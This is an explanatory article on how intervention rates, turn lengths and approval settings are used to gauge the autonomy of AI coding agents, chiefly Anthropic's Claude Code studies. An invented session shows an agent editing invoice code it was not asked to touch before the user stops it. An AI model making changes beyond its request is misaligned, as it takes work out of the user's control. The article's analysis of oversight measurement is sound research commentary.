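# Human intervention rates as public indicators of AI agent autonomy

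## What counts as an intervention, and what it is divided by

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools in a loop to carry out a goal. A coding agent, for example, reads files, edits them and runs commands on a programmer's computer until it finishes the job or somebody stops it. An intervention rate is the number of times people stop, redirect, correct or take over from an agent, divided by some amount of its work. AI companies and academic researchers publish these rates for coding agents, and makers of self-driving cars have long reported a similar rate to California's regulator. Readers commonly take a falling rate as a sign that the system has become more autonomous. Whether they are right depends on what the publisher counted and what it divided by, and publishers differ on both.

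Sources also define "agent" differently. Lassiter and Bent's *Defining AI Agents* (2026) presents OpenAI's definition, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", alongside one from Anthropic about language models that direct their own processes and use of tools. OpenAI's definition includes independence, which makes it awkward to ask how independent a given agent is. The programmer Simon Willison more plainly defines an agent as something that uses tools in a loop to achieve a goal, which leaves its degree of independence open to measurement. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) treats his definition as compatible with its own.

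### One session, step by step

Suppose a programmer maintains a booking website whose export file gives dates with the month first. She opens a coding agent in her terminal and asks it to put the day first. This session is invented, but real logs contain every kind of event in it.

The agent reads two files and searches the rest of the code for the function that formats dates. Each of these is a tool call, which is a single action by an agent, such as editing a file, running a command or sending a message. Before the agent runs the website's tests, the product shows the user an approval prompt, which is a request for permission. She approves, and the tests run. Under auto-approve, a setting that lets actions run without such prompts, the tests would have run without her doing anything.

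The agent then stops to ask whether it should also convert the exports already on the server. That is a clarification question, a stop the agent makes to ask the user something. She answers no. The agent edits the date function, then also changes the invoice code, which nobody asked for. She presses Esc. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, that key interrupts the model mid-response, according to Anthropic's list of shortcuts. Her keystroke is an interruption, an intervention that stops the agent partway through its work.

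The user types "leave the invoices alone". The agent undoes the stray edit, reruns the tests and reports success. She opens a fresh export, finds that one column still has the month first, and tells the agent. This message is pushback, meaning a correction, rejection or failure report that a user sends after the agent has stopped. The agent makes one more edit and reruns the tests, and she closes the window.

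The number of interventions in this example depends on the definition. If an intervention is any human act that stops, redirects, corrects or takes over from an agent, there were two, counting the keystroke and the instruction that followed it as a single event. The approval does not count because it let the agent carry on, although a refusal would have counted. Her answer to the question does not count either, because the agent had already stopped on its own. A stricter count, of interruptions only, gives one. A count of every human act after the opening request gives five.

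Researchers have not settled on one way of sorting these acts. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a collection of sessions from open-source developers, separates interruptions from pushback. In one interruption, a user asked for a change to a README file, the agent began running installation commands, and the user stopped it and resent the request word for word. In one failure report, the agent announced a successful fix and the user replied with a screenshot of the feature still broken. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), which simulates users of coding agents from recorded sessions, treats an interruption as one kind of pushback and a refused tool call as another. It also counts any question that doubts a choice the agent made as a correction. Pushback rates from the two schemes therefore measure different things and are not comparable without a recount.

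Some acts fit neither label. OpenAI's *Codex App Server*, the documentation of an interface to the company's coding agent Codex, describes one command that adds a user's message to work already under way and another that cancels the work and marks it "interrupted". If the programmer had been using Codex, she could have sent "leave the invoices alone" with the first command. The agent could have changed course in the same way, but a count of interruptions would have been zero.

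The count also depends on the software that reads the log. Apache SkyWalking's *Claude Code Glossary* lists the kinds of record that one open-source log reader extracts from Claude Code's files. The log reader skips the record of which permission setting was in force and the marker for an interrupted tool result, so an analyst who relied only on its output would find no interruptions of that kind.

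### Where a turn ends

The denominator, like the numerator, depends on how it is defined. A turn is the stretch of agent work between a human message and the moment the agent stops or is stopped. When Anthropic timed turns in Claude Code, it ended each turn when the agent finished, asked a question or was interrupted. Under that rule, the booking session has four turns, which end at the question, the Esc key, the first report of success and the second. Baumann and colleagues don't end a turn at a clarification question, so under their rule the session has three. The programmer interrupted once, so she interrupted in 25% or 33% of turns, depending only on which rule is used.

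Other publishers count differently. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, from a vendor's research blog, defines a turn as a run of interactions "bounded by human input". Read literally, that might end a turn at the approval too. Tool-call counts also vary. The session has ten tool calls, or eleven by Baumann and colleagues' method, which includes the separate tool Claude Code uses to ask structured questions.

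A session is a continuous series of turns in one run of the product, and where a run begins depends on the product. According to Anthropic's Claude Code glossary, a user can resume an old session or fork it into a new one, and the command /clear starts a fresh session. If two programmers do identical work with identical agents, but the first uses one long session and the second clears the conversation after each small job, the second will show far fewer interventions per session. Jellyfish Research still chose the session as its unit for studying supervision because its productivity measures fit sessions better than turns, which is a sensible reason but unrelated to autonomy.

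### Autonomy and capability

Autonomy is how far an agent works without human direction and oversight in a given deployment, while capability is how well it can perform. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Separating Capability from Permission* that an employee may be able to do a task and still need someone's approval before doing it. People easily confuse autonomy with capability because a more capable agent is safer to leave alone.

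In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) make the fullest argument for separating autonomy from capability. They define autonomy as the extent to which an agent "is designed to operate without user involvement", and they argue that the developer chooses it. Without changing an agent's model, tools or environment, the developer can require it to consult the user before every action or let it run to the end alone. A strong agent can therefore have little autonomy, and a weak one can have a great deal if its task is narrow enough. Their example of a weak agent with high autonomy is a program that can only call a calculator but runs calculations in the background all day with nobody watching.

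They make the case with one imaginary agent that gets the same request each time, to help the user understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022. Only the user's role changes.

As an *operator*, the user plans the work, and the agent acts only when called on, for example to suggest search queries, summarise a report or complete a line of code. As a *collaborator*, the user edits a plan the agent has drafted, hands over the reading but keeps the data analysis, and can take over the agent's share at any moment. As a *consultant*, the user may not be able to take over. The agent leads and asks for advice on which literature to pursue, and the user can pause it and request changes. An *approver* hears from the agent only when it meets an obstacle or is about to do something consequential, for example when it needs a password or approval for the format of the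 final report. An *observer* can only read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch.

Scales of this kind are much older than language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which adopts the five roles to rate risk inside companies, traces them to the ten levels that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for the remote control of undersea equipment.

The five sketches show that the same model can sit at any level, but not that capability is irrelevant, and Feng and colleagues grant that it may influence autonomy. If an agent cannot write the report, removing the pause button will not enable it to. Zheng and colleagues, who work at ExxonMobil, object that the five roles come with no procedure for judging what an agent can do or what would follow if it went wrong. They propose two scales, one for capability and one for the level the agent is permitted. Capability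 sets a ceiling, and the organisation picks a permitted level at or below it, based on the risk and whether anyone can undo the agent's actions. A coding agent that commits changes to a repository may be allowed more autonomy than an equally capable agent that issues commands to a chemical plant.

Feng and colleagues and Anthropic also disagree about what autonomy is a property of, which matters more for intervention rates. Feng and colleagues treat it as a property of an agent's design, while Anthropic describes it as an emergent characteristic of a deployment, shaped by the model's behaviour, the product's design and how the user supervises. When the programmer switches on auto-approve, the agent works with less oversight even though the developer has changed nothing. A product's documentation is a better guide to its design than an intervention rate, which is measured in use. If the rate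 indicates autonomy at all, it indicates autonomy in Anthropic's sense.

The design does limit what the rate can be, however. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) applied the five levels to 30 widely used agents and found that two, Browser Use's agent and Perplexity's Comet browser, gave users no means of involvement once a request was running. A count of mid-task corrections for such a product will be at or near zero however well it performs. The count is also low at the bottom of the scale, because an agent that completes one line of code when asked gives its user almost nothing to interrupt. A low rate is therefore compatible with both the most and the least autonomous designs. A single product can also operate at more than one level. Staufer and colleagues place ordinary chat at the operator level and "deep research", which the same product may offer, anywhere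 from consultant to observer. One rate for the whole product would average over both.

### Why outsiders want a number from real use

Intervention counts are hard to define, but people outside the companies still want them because the alternatives don't measure agent autonomy.

One alternative, which Cihon et al. proposed in *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, is to score an agent from its orchestration code, the program that links the model to its tools and to any human checks. This takes few resources and avoids the risk of running the agent. Feng and colleagues accept it as a preliminary step but object that code does not capture how the user and the agent interact. They object similarly to benchmarks, which score an agent on whether it completes set tasks. In their framework, an agent's autonomy can change while its capability stays the same, and a benchmark would not detect that change.

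Tests before release have the same gap. Anthropic observes that a well-known evaluation by METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete, takes place in an idealised setting with no human interaction and no real-world consequences. Such a test can establish whether an agent is able to complete a long job alone, but not whether people will let it. No test of the agent would have predicted that the programmer in the booking session would care about the invoice edit, or that she would be watching closely enough to catch it within seconds.

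Public documents do not show how often people intervene either. Staufer and colleagues worked from published material and correspondence with developers, and found a documented way to pause or stop the agent for 20 of the 30 products they studied. Finding out how often anyone uses these controls requires logs, and developers hold most of those. A published rate is appealing because it is one of the few figures available to outsiders that measures what people do with an agent, as opposed to what the agent can do or what its manual permits.

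### One log, three rates

An intervention rate can appear to rise or fall depending on the denominator, as an example covering two months of a coding agent's use illustrates. The counts are invented, but the two rates per turn match those Anthropic has published for newer and more experienced users of Claude Code.

| | Month A | Month B |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 100 | 100 |
| Turns | 1,000 | 400 |
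| Tool calls | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Interruptions | 50 | 36 |
| Interruptions per session | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| Interruptions per turn | 5% | 9% |
| Interruptions per tool call | 0.5% | 0.18% |

Accurate figures from the same log can support opposite claims about autonomy, depending on what interruptions are divided by. A company could show growing autonomy by reporting that interruptions per session had fallen by 28%, or that the agent now performed about 556 actions per interruption, up from 200, while a critic could reply that users now stopped one turn in eleven, up from one in twenty.

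The arithmetic behind this is short. The rate per turn equals the rate per session divided by the number of turns in a session:

Month A: 0.50 / 10 = 5%

Month B: 0.36 / 4 = 9%

Interruptions per session fell, but turns per session fell faster, from ten to four, so interruptions per turn rose. Meanwhile, the average turn grew from 10 tool calls to 50, which gave users more chances to interrupt it. Suppose the user had a 0.5% chance of stopping the agent at each tool call in both months. A turn due to run for 10 calls would be interrupted with probability 1 − 0.995^10, or about 5%, and one due to run for 50 calls with probability 1 − 0.995^50, or about 22%. The actual rate of 9% is low by comparison. The critic's number is correct, but it mostly reflects people handing over bigger pieces of work.

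The tool call is also a flawed denominator. An agent that bundles ten small edits into one command makes fewer calls for the same work, so its rate per call goes up. The rate per session, in turn, depends on how often users run /clear. If the users in Month B had cleared their conversations twice as often, the same interruptions would have been spread over 200 sessions, for a rate of 0.18.

The rate per turn is also flawed because a new turn normally begins when a human sends a message, so the rate divides one kind of human act by another. If users in Month B had sent a hundred more complaints after the agent had finished, and the agent had answered each without interruption, there would have been 500 turns and still 36 interruptions. The rate would have improved from 9% to 7.2% even though users were more dissatisfied. Anyone reading a rate per turn should therefore also look at the pushback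 and the average length of a turn.

Even a log with all of these counts would not show why the two months differed. The model may have improved, or an update may have made it easier to send a message without stopping the work, so that users steered where they used to interrupt. Users may also have moved on to jobs they understood less well and stopped noticing mistakes. A raw count cannot distinguish between these explanations, though more formal measures are meant to.

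Anthropic describes autonomy in practice as "co-constructed by the model, the user, and the product". Any intervention rate likewise depends on the agent, the product around it, and the person using it, together with the task that person brings. In the booking session, the agent strayed into the invoices, the product offered a key that would stop it, and a person who knew what the invoices were for happened to be looking at the screen. If she had been away from the screen, the agent would have made the same mistake, but the log would have shown no interruption.

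## Claude Code users: interruptions per turn in Anthropic's February 2026 study

In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, published on 18 February 2026, Anthropic reported that users with around ten sessions of experience interrupted Claude Code in about 5% of turns, and more experienced users in around 9%. Newcomers used full auto-approve in roughly 20% of sessions, while people who had reached 750 sessions used it in over 40%. Experienced users therefore gave the agent more autonomy even though they interrupted it more often, so treating a high interruption rate as a sign of low autonomy would rank the two groups in the wrong order.

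It is hard to tell from the published numbers why the two rates rose together. Anthropic thinks people move from approving each step to monitoring the work, which is one of several explanations that fit the data.

### What Anthropic counted and timed

Claude Code is Anthropic's own product, so the company can link requests and follow a piece of work from start to finish. The study used only interactive sessions, and the work in them was overwhelmingly programming. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), Anthropic's June follow-up on about 400,000 interactive sessions, describes non-interactive use as a substantial share of activity. Nobody is at the keyboard to press Esc during a non-interactive run, so the interruption rate excludes some of the most autonomous use of the product.

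The median turn lasted about 45 seconds from when Claude started working to when it stopped, and the median stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over several months. Nearly every percentile below the 99th was just as stable. But the 99.9th percentile, the duration that one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat after mid-January. In the June follow-up, a typical session had about four turns, so an average user would have a turn that long roughly once in 250 sessions.

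The interruption rate depends on which user actions count as interruptions. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), sending a message while tools are running does not stop the work. Claude receives the message when those calls finish and can change course within the same turn. Pressing Esc does stop the work. The main text of Anthropic's post describes interrupting as something users do "while it is working to provide feedback", which could cover either action. If only Esc counts, the 9% figure understates how often experienced users redirect the agent partway through a turn.

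Anthropic measured experience by the number of sessions on an account, and it included only accounts opened after 19 September 2025. An account opened on the first eligible day had about 150 days before the study came out, so its owner had to average five sessions a day to reach 750. The curve therefore starts with nearly everyone who tried the product and ends with a small group of very heavy users, and its margin of error widens towards that end. Anthropic expects the interruption rate to level off eventually and sees hints that it already has, but the limited data on heavy users make this difficult to confirm.

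### From approving to watching

Anthropic attributes the two rising rates to a change in how people supervise. New users approve each action before it happens, so they rarely need to stop one under way. Experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong.

The programmer with the booking website shows how this could work. If the product had asked her before every edit, she would have refused the request to change the invoice code. Under auto-approve, the edit began and she pressed Esc. Her attention and judgement were the same in both cases, but only pressing Esc counts as an interruption. Some people do work this way. In a Hacker News discussion of the study, one commenter reported running Claude Code with its permission checks off most of the time, but often switching back to see what it was doing because it was sometimes too clever for the commenter's good.

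Anthropic concedes that new users do not choose step-by-step approval, since Claude Code had it on by default. Part of the rise in auto-approve may therefore reflect people discovering a setting they would have preferred from the start, rather than growing trust.

It is also unclear how much supervising the new users did. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users approved 93% of permission prompts, and it warns that fatigue leads people to stop paying close attention to what they approve. By August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97% and announced that an automated check would replace most of the prompts by default. Users who approve prompts without reading them give up very little oversight by turning the prompts off.

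Refusing a prompt is also an intervention, even if it isn't counted as an interruption. Suppose that newcomers see two prompts per turn and refuse 7% of prompts. They would then refuse at least one prompt in about 14% of turns (1 − 0.93²), in addition to interrupting 5% of turns. Users on full auto-approve see no prompts, so they refuse none. Under these invented assumptions, the rate of all interventions would fall with experience while the rate of interruptions rose. Anthropic's post gives no combined figure, so it is unknown whether the overall rate rises or falls.

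A little algebra shows how much work the change of setting would have to do on its own. Let *m* be the interruption rate under manual approval and *a* the rate under full auto-approve, and suppose that neither changes as users gain experience. Taking 20% and 40% as the shares of auto-approve, and assuming that sessions of both kinds have equally many turns:

0.8*m* + 0.2*a* = 5%

0.6*m* + 0.4*a* = 9%

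The solution is *m* = 1% and *a* = 21%, so users would have to interrupt 21 times as often under auto-approve as under manual approval. A gap that large is possible, since users under manual approval can also reject an action at the prompt, but it seems more likely that something else changed too. Anthropic suggests that experienced users have better instincts for when to step in, which would raise the rate within each setting. Anthropic could test this by publishing the interruption rate for each setting, but the post reports only the combined rate.

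Harder tasks would also raise the rate within each setting. Anthropic notes in a footnote that experienced users may take on more challenging work, which would need more human input. This is credible because users in the study interrupted more often on complex tasks than on simple ones. To decide between the two explanations, one would have to compare new and experienced users on tasks of equal complexity, but the post breaks sessions down by complexity in one chart and by experience in another, not by both together.

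Some of the apparent effect of experience may be due to changes over the study period. Nobody who signed up after 19 September could have had hundreds of sessions in October, so experienced users' turns come mostly from the later months, when the models, the product and the work were all different. Anthropic found in its follow-up that the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% between October 2025 and April 2026, while the share spent deploying and running software grew from 14% to 21%.

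### Who was still there after 750 sessions

There is another explanation, which Anthropic's post does not raise, and on which no user changes at all. Suppose that two kinds of people sign up. Eighty per cent of them interrupt in 4% of turns, now and always, and the other 20% interrupt in 9%. If everyone produces the same number of turns, the average among newcomers is:

0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 9% = 5%

If users of the first kind gradually left until only the second kind remained, the average would be 9%. A chart of interruptions against experience would then rise from 5% to 9%, much as the published one does, even though no one had learned anything or changed their habits.

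Attrition could also produce the auto-approve curve. Suppose that 20 of 100 new users always use full auto-approve and 80 never do. If 16 of the first group and 24 of the second keep using Claude Code, the share using auto-approve rises from 20% to 40%, again without anyone changing their mind. The same shift can happen without anyone quitting. A user who ran one session a day from September onwards would have had about 150 sessions by publication, too few to appear at the far end of the curve.

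The users who leave may be the ones who rarely interrupt, and Anthropic's follow-up offers some indirect support for this. When a session ran into trouble, users whom Claude rated as novices abandoned it 19% of the time, against 5–7% for everyone else. Someone who gives up when the agent goes wrong does not steer it, and may not come back. But "novice" in that study refers to knowledge of the task at hand, so a senior engineer can be one, and abandoning a session does not mean abandoning the product. Attrition could also have the opposite effect. People who interrupt constantly because the agent keeps failing have a good reason to leave, and if they do, the rise from 5% to 9% understates how much the remaining users changed.

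The post groups turns by how much experience the account had at the time, so it cannot show whether individual users began to interrupt more often or whether the mix of users changed. Following the same accounts over time would show which. Among accounts that reached 750 sessions, an interruption rate near 5% in the first ten sessions would mean that the users changed, while a rate near 9% would mean that they had worked this way from the beginning. Anthropic can link sessions within Claude Code, so it could run this comparison, but the post does not report one.

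Heavy users interrupted Claude Code more often and also used auto-approve more, whether they developed these habits through experience or had them from the start. If experience changes people, today's newcomers will come to do both more, but if selection produced the curve, most of them won't.

### Why people stop the agent, and why it stops itself

Anthropic also looked at the reasons for stops, using samples of 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns. Claude analysed each interruption or pause together with the session around it and grouped similar reasons, and staff then merged some closely related groups and tidied their names. The most common were these:

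| Why Claude stopped itself | Share | Why users interrupted Claude | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or give it technical context it lacked | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to carry on alone | 7% |
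| To ask for credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Users who had enough help, wanted to take over or had changed their minds account for 19% of interruptions, and none of these reasons implies that the agent did anything wrong. Two other groups, totaling 49%, do suggest a problem, but the larger one combines corrections, which imply a mistake by the agent, with missing context, which the user may have forgotten to mention. The reasons in the right-hand column add up to 68%, so the list leaves out the causes of nearly a third of interruptions.

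The labels may be unreliable because Claude inferred users' reasons for interrupting, and nobody asked the users. When someone presses Esc and types nothing, Claude has little evidence to work from. Anthropic validated its classifications against internal data where it could, but privacy rules kept its staff from inspecting the underlying sessions. The very large sample reduces random error but doesn't correct for consistent mistakes in the labels.

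Still, the list of reasons gives Anthropic's monitoring account some support, since people who supply a technical correction mid-turn are evidently following what the agent does. The post doesn't break the reasons down by experience, so it doesn't show whether heavy users interrupt to correct the agent more often or have just grown less patient with a slow one.

### Questions and interruptions

Anthropic sorted 500,000 sessions by the complexity of the goal and compared how often Claude asked for clarification with how often users interrupted it. Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It also stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it, though Anthropic's text doesn't include a multiple for that difference. Claude's questions increased faster with complexity than users' interruptions did.

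Suppose, using invented figures, that Claude stops to ask a question in 4% of turns on simple tasks and 10% on the hardest, while users interrupt in 3% and 6%. Claude then asks questions 2.5 times as often on the hardest tasks as on simple ones. On the hardest tasks, however, it stops itself only about 1.7 times as often as users stop it, so "more than twice as often" would be true only of the comparison between simple and hard tasks.

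The first ratio is relevant to whether the agent can recognise when a task is beyond its ability. Anthropic reads it as a sign of "some calibration about its own uncertainty", but cautions that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask needless questions, and that features such as Plan Mode, in which the agent proposes a plan before changing anything, may affect how often it asks. The table of reasons also supports this caution, because requests for credentials and approval make up 23% of Claude's stops. Those requests depend at least partly on how someone set the agent up, since an agent that lacks a password has to ask for it however confident it is.

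The second ratio matters more for interpreting an intervention rate, because clarification questions can reduce interruptions. A question ends the turn, so the user can no longer interrupt it. If a developer trains a model to ask sooner, as Anthropic does with Claude for ambiguous tasks, questions replace some interruptions, and the interruption rate falls even though users have as much to decide as before. The balance may also differ between groups of users. Baumann and colleagues found the opposite pattern in their public logs of Claude Code sessions, with more interruptions than questions.

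### Turn duration and the "deployment overhang"

Anthropic calls the time an agent works before it stops an imperfect proxy for autonomy, though it seems a more direct measure than an interruption count. It is imperfect because a more capable model may finish the same job sooner, and subagents, which are helper agents that work in parallel, also shorten turns, while more ambitious tasks lengthen them. Anthropic had also just released a mode that generates text 2.5 times faster than usual, which would cut a 45-minute turn spent entirely on generating text to 18 minutes with no change in how closely anyone supervised.

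One Hacker News commenter took this further, arguing that a language model on a Raspberry Pi, a tiny hobbyist computer, might take six hours over a job that specialised hardware finishes in 20 seconds. Another replied that the recent Claude models all produce text at similar speeds. That is a fair defence of the trend within Claude Code, but it doesn't justify comparing turn lengths between companies.

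Turn duration also includes time the agent spends waiting. Jellyfish Research examined a small sample of the longest Claude Code turns in its own customers' data and found one that had lasted over three hours because an automated build-and-test process had not finished. In another, the agent was running a scheduled check every ten minutes and producing nothing. Both count as long stretches without human involvement, but the second showed no more autonomy than a simple timer.

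Several Hacker News readers objected to the choice of the 99.9th percentile. One called it cherry-picking, and another pointed out that the lower percentiles, which Anthropic published in an appendix, show no clear trend. Anthropic's reason for looking at the tail is that the longest turns reflect the most ambitious uses, which is sensible if the aim is to see where use is heading. But such an extreme percentile is sensitive to very small changes in who is using the product. For example, suppose that ambitious projects account for 0.5% of all turns, and that 20% of these turns run past 25 minutes and 10% run past 45. Then 0.1% of all turns exceed 25 minutes, so the 99.9th percentile is 25 minutes. If ambitious projects grow to 1% of turns, with the same durations, then 0.1% of all turns exceed 45 minutes, and the percentile rises to 45 while the median hardly moves.

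A change in users or their tasks can also lower the percentile, even if users trust the agent as much as before. Anthropic gives two possible reasons why the longest turns got shorter. Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February 2026, and people may have returned from holiday hobby projects to more tightly defined work. The critic who had looked up the lower percentiles proposed calculating them separately for each cohort of users.

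Anthropic sees a "significant deployment overhang", meaning that the models could handle more autonomy than people give them. It bases this claim on a fall in interventions among its own staff and on two arguments about turn length.

Anthropic's first piece of evidence is that the longest turns grew smoothly across model releases. It reasons that if capability alone drove turn length, the longest turns should have jumped with each new model, so existing models must have been capable of more autonomy than they exercised. But the chart plots a seven-day rolling average, which spreads any sudden jump over a week, and users who switch to a new model gradually would spread it further. Jellyfish Research did see a jump when it separated the models. In its data, the longest turns with Claude Opus 4.6 held between about 70 and 100 minutes in the spring of 2026, while those with the newer Opus 4.7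 rose above 150 minutes during early adoption and then settled near 90. Even if the growth was smooth, a gradual change in users or tasks would explain it as well as slowly growing trust would.

The second argument is a contrast with METR's evaluation, which estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete, half of the time, software tasks that take a person nearly five hours. The 99.9th percentile turn in Claude Code lasted about 42 minutes. Anthropic warns that the two numbers are not directly comparable, since one measures how long a human would need and the other how long the agent ran, but it still concludes that together they suggest users give models less latitude than the models can handle. Anthropic gives its own warning too little weight. An agent that works seven times as fast as a person would finish a five-hour task in about 43 minutes, which would eliminate the gap for the longest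 turns. A 50% success rate is also a strange standard for what a model can "handle", since a user can reasonably decline to delegate a job that the agent will fail half the time.

The contrast is even less informative for ordinary turns. The median turn takes 45 seconds, but a request to fix a date format takes that long because it is small. One of the study's defenders on Hacker News argued for looking at the tail because most tasks are quick questions or tiny fixes. If so, most short turns ended because the agent had finished, and they are not evidence that anybody was holding it back. A real overhang would consist of work that the agent would have done well but that users withheld or cut short. There may be a good deal of such work, but counting it would require data on what users did not delegate, which a log of turns does not contain.

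### How the press presented the rates

Outlets that covered the study disagreed over how much interruptions rose. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* said the rate "ticks up slightly", and its subheading said experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Latent Space's *Anthropic's Agent Autonomy study* said they interrupted almost twice as often. Both were describing a rise from 5% of turns to 9%, which is an increase of four percentage points, or 80%. With four turns to a session, interruptions would go from one every five sessions to one in a little under three. That is hard to call slight, although The Decoder was right to add that even experienced users leave more than 90% of turns alone. It also reported Anthropic's explanation about approving and monitoring. Latent Space put auto-approve among experienced users at more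 than 50%, but Anthropic's text says over 40%.

Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reported the important combination, that both rates rise, but it also wrote that experienced users interrupt more often during complex tasks. Anthropic found separately that interruptions rise with experience and that they rise with complexity. Combining the two findings presents one of the rival explanations as a result.

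TechRadar's *Anthropic claims half of its agent tool calls are to do with* was the version most likely to mislead. It twice named OpenAI as the study's author. It also reported that Claude Code was working autonomously for over 45 minutes, up from under 25 three months earlier, without mentioning that this described one turn in a thousand. The typical turn was sixty times shorter. The article included the finding that Claude asks questions more often than humans interrupt it, but left out that experienced users interrupt more than new ones.

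## AI company staff: interventions per session and work per instruction

Anthropic's remaining evidence for a deployment overhang comes from its own employees. According to Anthropic, the average number of human interventions per internal Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) had already described a similar fall over the preceding six months. The two sources give different figures for August, the only month they share, so they cannot reliably be joined into one ten-month trend.

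### Two figures for August 2025

The earlier study compared 200,000 internal Claude Code transcripts from February and August 2025. It counted human turns, which are the messages a person sends. It also recorded the longest run of consecutive tool calls in each transcript and rated the task's complexity from 1 (basic edits) to 5 (weeks or months of expert work).

| Average among Anthropic staff | February 2025 | August 2025 | December 2025 |
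|---|---|---|---|
| Human turns per transcript | 6.2 | 4.1 | |
| Longest run of tool calls | 9.8 | 21.2 | |
| Task complexity (1–5) | 3.2 | 3.8 | |
| Interventions per session | | 5.4 | 3.3 |

In Anthropic's August figures, sessions averaged 5.4 interventions but only 4.1 human turns. If people intervene by typing, human turns should outnumber interventions, because every session also has an opening request. The programmer with the booking website, for example, sent four messages but intervened only twice.

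One possible reason is that the second count includes actions that leave no message, such as pressing Esc or answering an approval prompt. Another is that the two studies drew on different sessions, or that a "session" in the second can span several of the first study's transcripts. The February 2026 post does not define an intervention in its text or footnotes and describes the internal sample only as Claude Code usage at Anthropic, so it is unclear which explanation is right.

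Anyone who joins the series has to choose how. Taking the first and last numbers, 6.2 and 3.3, gives a fall of 47%. Multiplying the two proportional changes gives a fall of 60%:

(4.1 / 6.2) × (3.3 / 5.4) = 0.40

Plotting all four points gives a third result, in which human involvement rose by 32% in August and then resumed its decline. The second method is the most defensible because it doesn't compare one study's number with the other's, but it works only if both counts respond the same way to the same change, and they may not. If refusals at approval prompts count as interventions, a move to auto-approve would cut interventions without changing the number of messages.

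The tool-call figure, 21.2, is the average of each transcript's longest run of calls. A transcript with runs of 3, 5, 8 and 24 calls has a longest run of 24 and an average run of 10. Anthropic summarised the figure by saying that Claude Code used to complete about 10 actions before needing human input and now completed around 20. Anthropic's June 2026 study of outside users reports about 10 actions per prompt, which is an ordinary average. Comparing the two figures would wrongly suggest that the agent had become half as independent.

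### Could the work have changed instead?

The average longest run more than doubled, which is evidence against the possibility that employees needed just as much help and interventions per session fell only because they broke their work into shorter sessions. Splitting sessions should have shortened the average longest run. For example, if someone splits the transcript above after its second run, the two halves have longest runs of 5 and 24, so the average falls from 24 to 14.5.

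A change in the kind of work is harder to dismiss. Transcripts that involved building new features grew from 14.3% to 36.9% of the total, and those that involved design or planning from 1.0% to 9.9%. Suppose, to give this explanation every advantage, that each of those sessions took a single message, the fewest possible, and that none fell into both groups. The other sessions must then have averaged 7.14 messages in February:

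0.153 × 1 + 0.847 × 7.14 = 6.2

If they still averaged 7.14 in August, the overall figure would have been:

0.468 × 1 + 0.532 × 7.14 = 4.3

Even this very generous case does not quite reach 4.1. So the shift between these types of task cannot explain the whole fall, although people may also have brought different jobs within each type. The fall is also more impressive because rated complexity rose, and outside users interrupt more on complex tasks.

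The second series has no accompanying measure of session length or agent activity, so there is no comparable evidence to rule out that staff split their work into more sessions. Splitting the same work into 64% more sessions would have produced the entire fall in interventions per session.

### What the success rate adds

Interventions might have fallen because staff grew bored with watching and let mistakes through. The success rate is a reason to doubt this, since neglect should have made the results worse. It also makes the second series more informative than a count alone would be.

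It is still weaker than it looks. Claude sorted the sessions into four levels of complexity, and the doubling in success applies only to the top level, whereas the intervention figure is an average over all sessions. If a tenth of sessions were in the top level, and interventions per session rose from 9 to 12 there but fell from 5 to 2.33 elsewhere, the overall average would fall from 5.4 to 3.3, as reported. People would then be stepping in more often on the tasks where success had doubled. The post also doesn't give the success rates. Success could have doubled from 10% to 20% or from 45% to 90%, and only the second would make it sensible to leave the agent alone.

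Claude also judged whether each session succeeded, but such judgements can be wrong. Amy Deng of METR (2026) had another model, GPT-5, assess 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of METR's technical staff, and found that it tended to count a session as successful when the user quit without objecting. Because it read each transcript alone, it also missed cases where a user opened a new session to retry a job that had failed in the previous one.

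If Claude makes the same mistakes, the success rate is not an independent check on the intervention count. If the programmer had noticed the wrong column in her export and closed the window without reporting it, the log would have contained one fewer intervention and, quite possibly, one more success. In its June study, Anthropic used a stricter standard, "verified success", which also requires hard evidence such as passing tests or a matching commit. Sessions by users rated as novices reached verified success only 15% of the time, but at least partial success 77% of the time. The internal series would be much more persuasive if Anthropic reported it by the stricter standard.

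The series is also ambiguous evidence for an overhang. Interventions could have fallen and success risen because staff were closing such a gap, or because the models had improved and staff had kept pace.

In August 2025, 132 engineers and researchers answered the survey that accompanied the first series. More than half said they could "fully delegate" no more than 20% of their work. In interviews, employees said they delegated tasks that were easy to check, unimportant or dull, and kept most design decisions for themselves. The transcripts therefore show the agent working on tasks that people who knew it unusually well had judged suitable.

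The makeup of the staff also changed. Anthropic tripled in size in the year to October 2026, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic发布内部就业报告* (华尔街见闻, 2026). If the company extended the series to the present, the latest figures would mostly describe people who were not there when the series began.

### Expertise and work per instruction

One security engineer at Anthropic recalled Claude proposing a solution that was "really smart in the dangerous way", the kind a very talented junior engineer might suggest. Someone without the engineer's experience would probably have accepted it, and the log would have shown one fewer intervention.

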